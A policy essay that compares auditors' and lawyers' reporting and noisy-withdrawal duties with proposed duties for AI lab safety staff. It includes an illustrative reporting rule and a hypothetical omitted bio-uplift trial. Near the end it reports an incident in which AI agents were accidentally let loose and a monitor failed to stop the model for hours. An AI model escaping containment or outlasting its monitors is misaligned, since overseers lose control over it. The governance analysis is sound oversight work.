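The public usually learns that an auditor has left, even if it never sees a Section 10A report. A listed US company must announce a change of auditor within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. It must say whether the auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed. It must also describe any serious disagreements over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years and since. Certain warnings from the auditor must be disclosed too, such as that it could no longer rely on management's statements.

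The company must then ask the former auditor to state in a letter to the SEC whether it agrees with this account, and publish the letter as an exhibit. A company that presents a bitter dispute as a routine change therefore risks having the auditor contradict it publicly.

If a company doesn't file the form, the PCAOB's *AS 1310* requires the auditor to notify both the company and the SEC in writing within five business days of determining that the relationship has ended. AS 1310 replaces an older notification rule. The SEC published a one-year postponement of the new standard, to 15 December 2026.

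In the United Kingdom, auditors must do more to explain their departures themselves. Under the Companies Act 2006, the departing auditor of a listed company must always send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving. Auditors of most private companies can skip the statement if they are leaving for one of several innocent reasons, such as giving up audit work, and know of nothing that shareholders or creditors should know about. The company has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it on the ground that the auditor is using it to publicise defamatory material. Unless the company goes to court, the auditor also sends a copy to Companies House, the public register.

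Both systems are a form of noisy withdrawal. Outsiders should learn more from the British one, because the auditor, rather than the company, writes the first account of the departure. But an auditor worried about a lawsuit can probably comply with a sentence or two that reveals very little.

### The test of independence

These duties are of little use if the auditor would rather not notice anything. The independence rules are meant to prevent this, and the general test is in the SEC's *§ 210.2–01* (2021), usually called Rule 2-01. The SEC will not treat an accountant as independent who is incapable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the audit. An accountant also fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude this, so an auditor who is perfectly honest can fail because of how a relationship looks. When a situation is not on the rule's list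 of forbidden relationships, the SEC first considers whether it would:

- give the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest,
- have the auditor check its own work,
- make the auditor act as a manager or employee of the client, or
- turn the auditor into an advocate for the client.

The rules are strict partly because the main worry is bias that auditors don't notice, rather than dishonesty. Cook (1950), then an SEC commissioner, argued in a speech that influences on an accountant's judgement are most dangerous when the accountant does not recognise them. Someone of complete integrity may therefore lack independence. Asking auditors whether they feel biased would not reveal much, which is why so much of Rule 2-01 consists of flat prohibitions.

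An auditor with a stake in a client's share price would lose money by reporting bad news. An accounting firm therefore may not own any shares in a company it audits, and neither may the people working on the audit or their immediate families. Someone who unexpectedly inherits a client's shares must dispose of them within 30 days. The people working on the audit and their immediate families also may not owe more than $10,000 on a credit card from a bank that the firm audits.

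An audit firm may not keep its client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audit or recruit its executives. In most of these cases the firm would later have to check its own work, as Andersen did when it audited Enron transactions on which it had also been a paid consultant. The firm also may not act as the client's lawyer or expert witness, because advocates take their client's side. It may give tax advice if the audit committee approves it in advance. An audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling non-audit services to the client, and the firm may not charge the client a fee that depends on a result.

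*Partner rotation.* The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit may serve for five years in a row and must then stay away for five. Other partners with important roles on the audit may serve for seven years and must then stay away for two. A partner who has approved the same accounting for a decade would have to admit an old mistake to object to it, but a new partner would not. The firm can keep the client indefinitely, because only the partners have to rotate.

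A cooling-off rule bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant worked on its audit for the firm in the year before the new audit began. Rule 2-01 extends the ban to other people with influence over the accounts, including directors. An auditor who hopes for a job with the client may go easy on it, and staff still at the firm may defer to a former boss. Because the ban applies to the firm, a company that hires its audit partner too soon has to find a new auditor.

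*Appointment by the audit committee.* In practice, managers used to choose who would check their figures. Since 2002 that choice has belonged to the audit committee, so an executive can't simply replace an audit firm for asking awkward questions. The committee must also settle the auditor's disagreements with management, and it can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense.

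By these standards, safety staff are far from independent. They work for the developer, often own its shares, and may be testing safeguards that they or their close colleagues built. Their reports can still be valuable, since WorldCom's internal auditors were not independent either and they uncovered the fraud. But if safety staff raise no concerns, their lack of independence gives outsiders less reason to take that as a sign that nothing is wrong.

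### The client still pays

Critics have long objected that these rules leave the most important tie in place, because the company still pays its auditor. The audit committee controls the fee, but it pays with the company's money, and its members may have approved the decisions that the auditor should question, as Enron's directors had. A large client can be worth decades of fees. Rotating the partner does little to reduce the pressure to keep that client, because a partner who loses the account still has to face colleagues who wanted to keep it.

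Defenders of the system reply that an accounting firm has many clients, and its reputation with all of them is worth more than any one fee. Andersen's case supports both sides. Concern for its reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts, but the firm did not survive the scandal, which warned other firms of the risk. A regulator or stock exchange could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on companies. This would end auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit, but a public body would have to choose and pay thousands of auditors.

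Strict independence rules also leave companies with fewer auditors to choose from. Only the larger firms can audit a big multinational, and any that already sell it services forbidden to its auditor are disqualified. At a conference in June 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, described a company whose audit committee complained that independence restrictions had left it with no choice of auditor (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). The shortage could be worse in AI, where few outsiders can evaluate the most capable models.

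Hohl's office is reviewing the independence rules, partly because private equity investors are buying into accounting firms, which could create new conflicts of interest. Hohl denied any plan to weaken the rules. The PCAOB's own independence standards partly overlap with these rules, and it expects its staff to have a proposal on those standards ready for the board in the first quarter of 2027.

### The 2023 proposal to search for more violations

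An independent auditor may be more willing to report an illegal act, but must first find it. The PCAOB (2023) proposed on 6 June to require auditors to do more to find such acts. The proposal, often called NOCLAR (noncompliance with laws and regulations), would have replaced a standard that dates from 1988.

Auditors could no longer have limited their search by separating direct from indirect effects. They would have had to identify every law whose violation could reasonably have a material effect on the accounts, assess the risk that the company had broken any of these laws, and look for signs that it had. They would also have had to learn how managers keep the company within the law. Auditors would have reported possible violations to management and the audit committee, then reported again after evaluating them.

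The PCAOB argued that breaches of environmental or money-laundering laws affect the accounts indirectly but can still cost investors a great deal in fines, especially when they go undetected for a long time. It had also found that the distinction between direct and indirect effects confused investors. According to the PCAOB's *Statement on Proposed New Standard Regarding Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations*, investors expect auditors to catch material illegal acts, but the existing standard states that an audit includes no procedures specifically designed to detect all of them.

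At a frontier developer, the auditor's list would probably have included laws on privacy, copyright and AI safety, since a large fine or a court order against a model could affect revenue. The auditor would then have had to ask how the company makes sure it obeys those laws. Safety staff would have supplied part of the answer, which would have brought auditors much closer to their work than usual. The audit would still not have covered dangers that involved no breach of the law, or that threatened the public without affecting the company's accounts.

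Audit firms objected strongly. One of them, RSM, argued in its comment letter, *PCAOB Rulemaking Docket Matter No. 051*, that the work would go beyond an audit of financial statements and take in operational, environmental and privacy matters. Even if the PCAOB wanted auditors to concentrate on laws that might be material, RSM argued, they would have to consider each law before they could leave it out, and a multinational company is subject to thousands.

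This also led to the complaints about cost. Accountants are not trained to interpret most of these laws, so opponents expected audit firms to hire lawyers and other specialists and charge companies for them, largely to confirm that most laws did not matter to the accounts. Companies also feared losing the right to keep their lawyers' advice confidential in court if they showed it to auditors. Two of the PCAOB's five board members shared enough of these concerns to vote against issuing the proposal.

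The PCAOB never adopted it. In November 2024 its staff published guidance on the existing rules, and a spokesperson said the board would take no further action that year (Ho, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*, 2024). New leaders dropped nearly all of the board's pending projects in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

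Within weeks, on 23 June, the board asked the public whether to revisit the idea, according to Ho (2026) in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*. In August the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, recommended in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) that the board make it a priority. This is a little surprising after the fight over the 2023 version, but the profession may expect a new rule eventually and prefer to help write a milder one.

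The PCAOB is again working to change the standard. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes the aim as a "scalable, risk-based approach" and shows that staff were still developing a project plan in late November 2026. There is no date for a new proposal.

### The international accountants' code

Accountants in many other countries already have broader duties concerning illegal acts under the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants. These provisions took effect in July 2017 and bind accountants where national professional bodies or regulators have adopted them. The provisions cover laws that directly determine amounts in the accounts and laws fundamental to the business. The code's examples include laws on data protection, environmental protection, and public health and safety.

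An auditor who suspects a violation must raise it with management and, where appropriate, the directors, and advise them to put it right. If their response is inadequate, the auditor must consider whether the public interest calls for further action, such as resigning or telling a public authority. The code allows the auditor to breach professional confidentiality to tell an authority if local law permits it, but does not require the auditor to do so. In deciding, the auditor considers whether there is credible evidence of substantial harm to investors, creditors, employees or the general public. The harm need not be financial, so a threat to people's lives could count.

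The code also covers accountants employed by companies, whom Section 10A leaves out. Senior accountants, such as chief financial officers, have duties close to an auditor's and must try to get the violation corrected. Junior accountants must tell their immediate superior, or the next person up if the superior seems to be involved. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has adopted its own version for its members, but without the general freedom to disclose a client's or employer's confidential information to the authorities.

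## The case for requiring safety staff to report up

Under the international code, accountants employed by a company have a personal duty to report wrongdoing, even though they are not independent of the company. Safety staff could have a similar duty to report up the chain, going no further than the board.

### Who has proposed it

Hardly anyone has proposed a reporting duty for safety staff at AI labs. The only explicit proposal seems to be a single sentence in *Beyond the Safety Theater* (2025), a post on Danial Amin's personal website. The post proposes giving senior employees "a legal obligation to report safety violations" and compares this to the fiduciary duties of corporate officers. It does not specify who should receive the reports or how strong the evidence must be.

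A few other proposals come close to requiring safety staff to report up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside developers with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would report their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually the worst concerns to the government. This is an up-the-ladder procedure, but it binds the evaluators, not the developer's own staff.

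*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends requiring technical teams in a possible government-led project to build artificial general intelligence to report specified dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders. Team members who disagree about a risk would also have a dissent channel, which would have to resolve their concerns as well as record them. A surrogate could speak for them to keep them anonymous. However, the reporting requirement applies to teams rather than individuals, and using the dissent channel is voluntary.

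*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) adapts other parts of the Act that produced Part 205: personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. A 2025 transparency proposal from Anthropic would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework and describe how employees can raise concerns. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* considers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest bill in Congress. That bill would protect employees who disclose dangers but would not require them to do so.

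The case for a personal duty rests mainly on what law professors and regulators have written about corporate lawyers, and on a few experiments on whistleblowing. None of that work was about AI, so applying it to safety staff is an inference.

### What directors do not hear

The theory of gatekeepers began as a question about liability. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed a wrong nor were its main beneficiaries, but could have prevented it. Safety staff fit this original theory poorly because they have no signature to withhold.

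They fit better with a later version of the theory, from John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University. In his book on gatekeepers, Coffee argues that "all boards of directors are prisoners of their gatekeepers" (quoted in Maier's review of the book, *Gatekeepers*). By gatekeepers he meant auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and rating agencies. Even able directors can do no better than the professionals who advise and warn them. The directors of a frontier developer depend in the same way on the people who test its models, and they usually hear from those people through executives who have a launch date to meet.

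More diligent directors would help only a little. Harvey Goldschmid, an SEC commissioner when the agency adopted Part 205, recalled in *A Lawyer's Role in Corporate Governance* (2003) that directors spent 30 to 40 hours a year on the job around 1970. He also recalled that the directors of Penn Central, a railroad that went bankrupt, reportedly received almost no realistic financial information. By 2001 the average director spent about 150 hours a year, and Enron and WorldCom failed anyway. About three hours a week is not much time to learn what a company's technical staff know.

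Goldschmid concluded that independent directors need lawyers and accountants to bring them information, and that a duty to report up would make this happen. It would also move some serious legal questions from managers to directors. Goldschmid guessed, when the duty was only three months old, that wrongdoing would stop in more than 90% of cases once the directors were involved.

Some developers already have most of the structure needed for up-the-ladder reporting. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab with internal channels for reporting worrying model behaviour, an anonymous channel for reporting noncompliance, an executive safety officer and oversight by the board. A duty to report would require employees to use these channels in some cases. At OpenAI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a safety advisory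 group can handle a report urgently when a severe risk develops quickly, and its chair should then coordinate with the company's leadership. The passage describing this fast track does not mention the board.

### Loyalty to the company

Going over a manager's head feels disloyal, and lawyers have long cited loyalty as a reason not to report. *Duties to Organizational Clients* (Simon, 2016) argues that they owe loyalty to the organisation rather than its senior managers, and calls confusing the two the "Managerialist Fallacy". Simon defines an organisation as its rules about who decides what, the duty to decide in its interest, and the division of its property. Loyalty to the organisation means respecting that structure, which in a company puts the board above the managers. When critics accused Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, of helping the company mislead investors, its lawyers answered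 that their job was to find a legal way to do what clients asked. The requests came from senior managers, some of whom courts later convicted of fraud, and the dispute was about whether those managers could speak for Enron.

Another of Simon's examples, which is closer to AI, involves a manager who commits large sums of money against the board's specific instructions. The manager has broken no other rule, and the company's lawyer does not know whether the spending will do any harm. Simon thinks the lawyer should still inform the board, because the manager had no authority to spend the money. Suppose that an AI lab's board has adopted a safety framework that forbids releasing a model before a certain test, and an executive releases one without running the test. On Simon's reasoning, an evaluator who tells the directors is being loyal to the company, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

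Simon's argument is about lawyers, but part of it rests on the general law of agency, which also covers employees. Agents should pass on relevant information that they know the principal would want. Safety staff arguably already owe their company this duty. In practice, telling a supervisor would probably be enough to meet it, and the case of WorldCom's accountants shows how little that can achieve. A statute could require the information to go further up the company.

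Simon also argues that a mandatory rule can damage working relationships less than a voluntary one. Lawyers who must report can say that they had no choice and that the report implies no personal judgement of the manager. Evaluators could say the same to their own managers. Before filing anything, they could also tell the manager that they will have to report the problem unless the company fixes it by Friday. Coffee (2003), in *The Attorney as Gatekeeper*, expected gatekeeping duties to increase lawyers' leverage over their clients, probably through conversations like this.

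Some experimental evidence suggests that a duty to report changes behaviour. In a laboratory game in Schmolke and Utikal's *Whistleblowing* (2016), one player could make a larger profit through misconduct at the others' expense. The others found out and could inform an authority with the power to punish the wrongdoer. Schmolke and Utikal compared a reward for reporting, a fine for silence, and a command to report with no money attached. All three increased reporting, and fines increased it most. One explanation for the command's effect is that a legal rule can change what people think is right, or what they think others expect of them.

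However, players hurt by the misconduct were more likely to report it than players who profited from it or were unaffected. Safety staff who own shares in their company may profit from a smooth launch. Players in a laboratory experiment also do not risk their careers by reporting.

Paying people does not reliably get them to report. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, compared rewards, protections, duties and liabilities in survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees, and found that offering money sometimes led to less reporting. A duty to report inside the company also matches what most whistleblowers already do. Pacella (2016), in *Conflicted Counselors*, cites a survey in which only 2% had gone outside their company without also reporting inside it.

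### A written answer that stays inside

A duty to report is worth more if someone has to respond to the report. Simon suggests General Motors (GM) as an example of what can happen when information is not shared. For nearly ten years, GM failed to fix a life-threatening defect that kept airbags in some of its cars from deploying. Its lawyers had some of the relevant information from lawsuits over crashes. Engineers trying to find the cause did not ask for it because they believed legal confidentiality barred them from seeing it. The lawyers later said they would have handed it over. A rule requiring a written report and a written answer might have put the two groups in contact much sooner.

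Companies tend to dislike such records. Simon knows of several complex cases in which lawyers advised against a written report of an investigation, and he says boards are sometimes told not to ask for one because the government or an opponent in court might obtain it. He thinks complex matters are likely to be analyzed and discussed less well without a written report. If he is right, letting safety staff report up without a written record would protect the company in court but leave its directors less able to judge a technical dispute.

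Reporting inside the company limits the spread of dangerous information, an advantage that the literature on lawyers had little reason to consider. Evidence of accounting fraud is rarely dangerous in itself, but a report about an AI model might explain how to get around its safeguards or which steps of a weapons project it helps with. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed public reports on developers could expose vulnerabilities and proprietary information. A report that goes only to a safety officer and the directors avoids most of that risk. Employees also have one less excuse to stay silent, because they need not wonder whether raising a problem would help an attacker.

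### An illustrative rule

The following text adapts Part 205 to safety staff. It is only an illustration, and no legislature or regulator has proposed it.

1. This rule applies to employees of a frontier developer who assess, reduce or monitor the dangers of its models.
2. An employee must report credible evidence that the company has broken its safety framework. An employee must also report credible evidence that a safety document the company has published, or is about to publish, omits or misstates a result that a reasonable reader would consider important.
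3. The employee must send a written report within two working days to the senior officer responsible for safety. If the officer seems to be involved, the report goes straight to the directors under clause 5.
4. The officer must reply in writing within five working days, or before the model's release if that is sooner. The reply must address the evidence and state what the company will do.
5. If no adequate reply arrives in time, the employee must promptly send the report and any reply to a committee of directors who do not work for the company.
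6. The company must keep every report and reply for five years, and may not penalise anyone for reporting in good faith.

Unlike Part 205, the rule sets fixed deadlines, because a "reasonable time" could easily run past a launch date. It also requires a written record, and it does not let junior staff pass the duty to a supervisor, because some complaints at WorldCom stopped with supervisors. Clause 2 covers broken promises in a safety framework even where no law makes them binding. The right trigger and the choice of enforcer are both open to argument.

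Clause 3 requires someone to be in charge of safety. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no mention of an executive risk officer when it assessed OpenAI. Clause 5 exists mainly because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, such an officer may have reasons to play down bad findings or may lack the standing to make other executives act on them. The ban on penalties in clause 6 matters because the rule would make reporting part of the job, and AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that existing laws do not consistently protect people who raise concerns as part of their job.

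### A missing test result

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday 15 April 2027. On Monday 5 April an evaluator reads the draft system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it was tested. The evaluator had run a trial in which volunteers with no training in biology tried to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Of those who used the model, 60% produced a workable plan, compared with 25% of those who had only a search engine. The company then added a filter that blocks such questions, and in a second trial the two groups did about equally well. The draft describes only the second trial and says the model gives beginners "no meaningful help".

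Without a duty, the evaluator might raise this with a manager, who says that the filter has solved the problem. The point is fair and the manager may well believe it, but anyone who steals the model or gets around the filter will have the same model that was tested in the first trial. The evaluator isn't sure that this is worth arguing about ten days before launch and drops it, so the directors never hear about the first trial.

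Under the illustrative rule, the evaluator must report, because the omitted result comes from the evaluator's own records and a reader would obviously want to know about it. On Tuesday 6 April the evaluator sends the safety officer a page containing both results and the sentence from the draft. The page doesn't need to describe the procedure itself. The officer has until 13 April to reply.

The officer might find that the people grading the first trial knew which volunteers had used the model, which made the result unreliable. If the reply explains this and the records support it, the duty ends. It also ends if the company adds the first trial to the system card. The release would then go ahead on schedule, and readers would know how much depends on the filter.

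Suppose instead the officer replies on Monday 12 April that the legal team has approved the wording. The reply does not address the evidence, so on Tuesday the evaluator sends it and the report to the directors' committee. The directors have two days to correct the card, postpone the release or side with the officer.

Their decision could have legal consequences. If the company's safety framework commits it to publishing any result this high, leaving the result out violates the framework. According to *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, California's SB 53 makes the commitments in a large developer's framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Directors who side with the officer will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. But the evaluator has no further duty, even if the misleading card goes out on Thursday.

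### Would managers shut safety staff out?

If safety staff have to report what they learn, managers may stop inviting them to meetings, or discuss bad results by phone and leave no record. Opponents of reporting duties for lawyers predicted that lawyers would likewise hear less and so prevent less wrongdoing.

Simon replies that managers never had much confidentiality to lose. A company's lawyer may already have to tell others in the company what a manager said, and the company can choose to disclose it to outsiders, even if that hurts the manager. A new board or a bankruptcy trustee can also disclose it. An evaluator is even less able to promise a manager secrecy from the board.

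The objection also assumes that lawyers learn about wrongdoing mostly from the wrongdoers. Kim (2016), in *Inside Lawyers*, sorts information by whether it comes from the people responsible or from someone else, and by whether it arrives formally or informally. Critics of reporting duties worry mainly about one of the four resulting kinds, informal talk with the people responsible. Kim doubts that such talk is the main source even for a company's top lawyer. It is probably less important still for safety staff, who produce much of the evidence themselves. In the invented case, the evaluator ran both trials and didn't need anyone to confess. A manager who wanted to keep evaluators from learning the results would have to find someone else to run the tests.

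The objection that a reporting duty would lead people to withhold information is stronger for decisions than for test results. An evaluator may know that the company ran only six of ten tests but not whether an executive cancelled the rest to save time, and managers could discuss that without safety staff present. Charnock and colleagues see the same risk with outside evaluators, whose presence might lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Kim accepts that some information may be lost under a duty and asks whether the gains are larger. Simon, who favours the duty, admits that there is virtually no evidence on the net effect of confidentiality. A duty on safety staff would therefore probably catch omitted results more reliably than bad reasons for a release.

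### Would reports become box-ticking?

People who face a penalty for not reporting may report everything to be safe. A safety officer with hundreds of reports would soon start sending a standard reply and could overlook the few serious reports.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory game in which protecting whistleblowers produced more reports, as expected, but not the improvements in detection and deterrence that the paper's theory predicted. Reports became less informative, though this and unfounded claims did not fully explain the lack of improvement. The experiment did not test a duty to report, but penalties for silence would presumably encourage even more people to report on thin evidence.

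Defenders of a duty can answer that much depends on the details of the rule. If employees must identify a particular result and the document that omits it, they can't file a vague worry just to be safe. The standard for evidence can exclude rumours, as it does under Part 205. But if the standard is too high, staff who kept quiet could nearly always say that the evidence was debatable. Routine reporting would also help, because a report about a serious discrepancy looks less like an accusation if evaluators file several reports a year about small ones.

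Empty replies are harder to prevent, because an officer can answer every report on time, give plausible reasons, and change nothing. Under the illustrative rule, the employee who made the report has to notice this and go to the directors, which means telling the company's most senior safety official that the answer was not good enough. A company could spare employees this by having them report straight to a committee of directors, as lawyers can with Part 205's special committees, but the directors would then have to read every report.

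## The case for requiring staff to leave or report outside

A duty to report up does little good when the directors already know about the problem and accept it, as Enron's directors apparently did. Suppose that in the case of the missing test result, the directors side with the safety officer. The evaluator's duty is then over, even though nobody outside the company knows that anything is wrong. A stronger rule would require the evaluator to resign, tell a regulator, or both.

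The SEC had come close to asking some employees to resign or report outside the firm well before Enron. In 1992 it published a report on a brokerage firm whose chief legal officer had learned of a colleague's crime. The SEC did not charge the lawyer, but it concluded that legal and compliance officers who learn of misconduct must take steps to see that the firm deals with it. Its examples of such steps included going to the board, resigning and telling the regulators. In 2002 it proposed a rule for lawyers with fixed steps and deadlines.

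### The November 2002 proposal

The proposed duty began only after a lawyer had reported up and had not received an appropriate response within a reasonable time. The lawyer also had to reasonably believe that a material violation was continuing or about to happen, and that it was likely to do substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. A lawyer at an outside firm then had to do three things, which the SEC set out in order:

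- Stop representing the company at once, and say that the reason was "professional considerations".
- Tell the SEC in writing, within one business day, about the withdrawal and give the same reason.
- Promptly disown anything in the company's filings that the lawyer had helped prepare and believed was, or might be, materially false or misleading.

In-house lawyers could keep their jobs, but they had one business day to tell the SEC that they intended to disown a document, and then had to disown it promptly. If the violation was already over, both kinds of lawyer could take these steps but did not have to. Lawyers who had reported to a qualified legal compliance committee were exempt, which would have given companies a good reason to set one up.

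The chief legal officer also had to tell any replacement lawyer that the previous one had left because of professional considerations. Without this notice, a company could have hired a more compliant lawyer who knew nothing about the dispute.

The SEC expected to receive few notices. To estimate the paperwork, it assumed about ten a year in total from roughly 18,200 companies, with each notice taking ten hours to prepare. It admitted that it could not be precise and asked lawyers how often companies ignored their warnings.

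### The January 2003 alternative

More commenters opposed noisy withdrawal than supported it, and most asked the SEC for more time. The SEC therefore left the requirement out of the reporting-up rule it adopted in January 2003 and asked for comments on a second version, in which the company would report the lawyer's withdrawal.

The alternative set a higher standard of evidence, requiring the lawyer to conclude that there was "substantial evidence" of a continuing or imminent violation. An outside lawyer would then withdraw and give the company written notice. An in-house lawyer would stop working on anything connected with the violation and tell the company in writing that its response was inadequate. Neither would have to contact the SEC or disown a filing.

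The company then had two business days to disclose the lawyer's notice, and the circumstances behind it, on a public form such as the 8-K. If it did not, the lawyer could tell the SEC but did not have to. Investors would have learned of the dispute directly, though in the company's words, much as they do when an auditor resigns.

The SEC also asked whether a company should be able to keep the notice private if a committee of independent directors decided that the departing lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since fixed the problem. The committee would have acted on the advice of a lawyer who had not been involved. This exception could have left a large gap in the requirement, because the same directors might already have rejected the departing lawyer's report.

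The comment period closed on 7 April 2003. The SEC never adopted either version, so a listed company does not have to announce that its lawyers have quit in protest.

### Would clients stop confiding in their lawyers?

The American Bar Association warned that noisy withdrawal would create divided loyalties and drive "a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which insures law firms, predicted that clients would keep lawyers out of meetings where they might hear something that would trigger the reporting process.

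Simon's reply to the similar objection against reporting up, that managers never had much secrecy from their own company, does not work here because the company is the client and reporting out exposes its secrets to the government. Supporters can answer fairly well that no notice goes out unless the company has heard the lawyer's evidence and failed to respond properly. The company can keep the matter private by stopping the violation or, with the board's consent, having a lawyer assert a colorable defence. A company prepared to do either has little reason to hide things from its lawyers.

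Simon told the SEC that even "considerably more demanding reporting obligations" would be consistent with a plausible view of companies' interest in confidentiality. Koniak and other academics argued that reporting up would not be enough without noisy withdrawal, because a company could receive the report and refuse to fix the problem.

Companies still open their books to auditors, even though an auditor may have to report to the SEC. But a listed company must have an audit, while it can easily hold a meeting without its lawyers. So the bar's prediction seems plausible for some meetings, though nobody has measured how many.

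Other objections were more specific to the legal profession. The Conference of Chief Justices said the rule would intrude on the states' authority over legal ethics, and foreign law firms said it would force them to break their home countries' laws. One commenter expected lawyers to be sued whether or not they complied. Some argued that Congress had never authorised the rule, and they could point to legislators' own remarks, including Enzi's assurance to the Senate.

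A vague signal can also mislead people. Lawyers leave clients over unpaid bills and conflicts of interest, and "professional considerations" could describe either. An innocent company would struggle to correct the impression without revealing the legal advice it had received. Another commenter complained that the notice "does little to warn investors about what is going on". Under the November proposal, the SEC could make inquiries before anyone traded on the news, but investors might hear nothing for months. Under the January alternative, investors would have heard within days, but with a greater risk of drawing the wrong conclusion.

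### Spiegel's missing annual report

Spiegel, a catalogue retailer that owned the clothing chain Eddie Bauer, is a real test case for these arguments. Its lawyers told the people in charge that the company was breaking the law, and the people in charge overruled them.

Spiegel had lent freely to customers with poor credit, and many of them stopped paying. By 14 February 2002 its auditor, KPMG, had drafted a report expressing "substantial doubts" that Spiegel could stay in business, according to the SEC's complaint. Spiegel's annual report was due in March and would have had to include KPMG's warning.

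Stephen Crimmins, whom a federal court appointed to examine Spiegel's finances, described what followed in a report attached to Spiegel, Inc.'s *Form 8-K* (2003). In late May, Spiegel's managers in Chicago strongly recommended filing the annual report, and so did KPMG and the company's outside lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. But Michael Otto and his family, in Hamburg, owned all the voting shares. On 31 May two committees of the board, made up of Otto and current or former executives of his private company, refused to file it. They feared that suppliers who read the warning would stop giving Spiegel credit.

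Spiegel filed no regular reports for 15 months. During that time, its shareholders did not learn that their equity had shrunk from $792 million to $215 million in a few months. The company had also understated its 2001 losses in a press release. It began filing again in February 2003, when it faced an SEC investigation. The SEC sued on 7 March, and Spiegel filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

Under the November proposal, Kirkland & Ellis would almost certainly have had to withdraw after the Hamburg meeting, because the violation was continuing and hurting investors, and the directors had refused to end it. The SEC would have received a notice in June 2002, about eight months before Spiegel resumed filing. According to a case summary by Quimbee, a legal study site, Crimmins thought a noisy-withdrawal rule might have alerted the agency sooner.

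However, the SEC already had some warning, because the annual report was visibly missing. Spiegel had blamed unfinished loan agreements in its notices of late filing, the SEC (2003) alleged, and Nasdaq was threatening to delist its shares. From a lawyers' notice, the SEC would mainly have learned that the excuse was false, or at least that Spiegel's own lawyers did not accept it. That helps a regulator decide which of many late companies to investigate. Investors would have benefited only if the SEC had then acted quickly.

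The January alternative would probably have been less effective. It relied on the company to file a form announcing the lawyers' departure, and Spiegel was already refusing to file other required forms. If Spiegel had not filed this one, the lawyers could have told the SEC, but they would not have been required to.

A German executive had asked Spiegel's second law firm, White & Case, to review the American lawyers' advice. White & Case agreed with the advice but did not report this up the ladder. Crimmins thought the German managers might have given way if it had. Even in this case, where the directors knew the facts and refused to act, the company's lawyers had not used every chance to persuade them.

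### What departing AI staff have disclosed

Several safety staff at AI companies have voluntarily resigned and publicly explained why. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI (getting AI systems to do what people intend), left in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety had lost out to new products. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "increasingly marginalized" there. Both described the company's priorities rather than a particular test or model.

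Two people who left AI labs in February 2026 disclosed even less about dangerous models. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. In an essay for *The New York Times*, Hitzig warned that ChatGPT could use what people had told it about matters such as their health to manipulate them, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026).

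David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which he announced in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, is much closer to a lawyer disowning a filing. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plants do, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

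Robinson also described specific failures. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a somewhat sensational Chinese account of the essay, OpenAI accidentally let loose a group of AI agents that summer, in an event later known as the Hugging Face incident. The company strengthened its security, but its defences soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but didn't shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson added that he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

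A regulator could check the two and a half hours against the company's records, so that detail is more useful than a complaint about priorities. But Robinson did not say that any of the 12 safety reports was false. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the main problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. A duty to resign would not obviously fix that culture.

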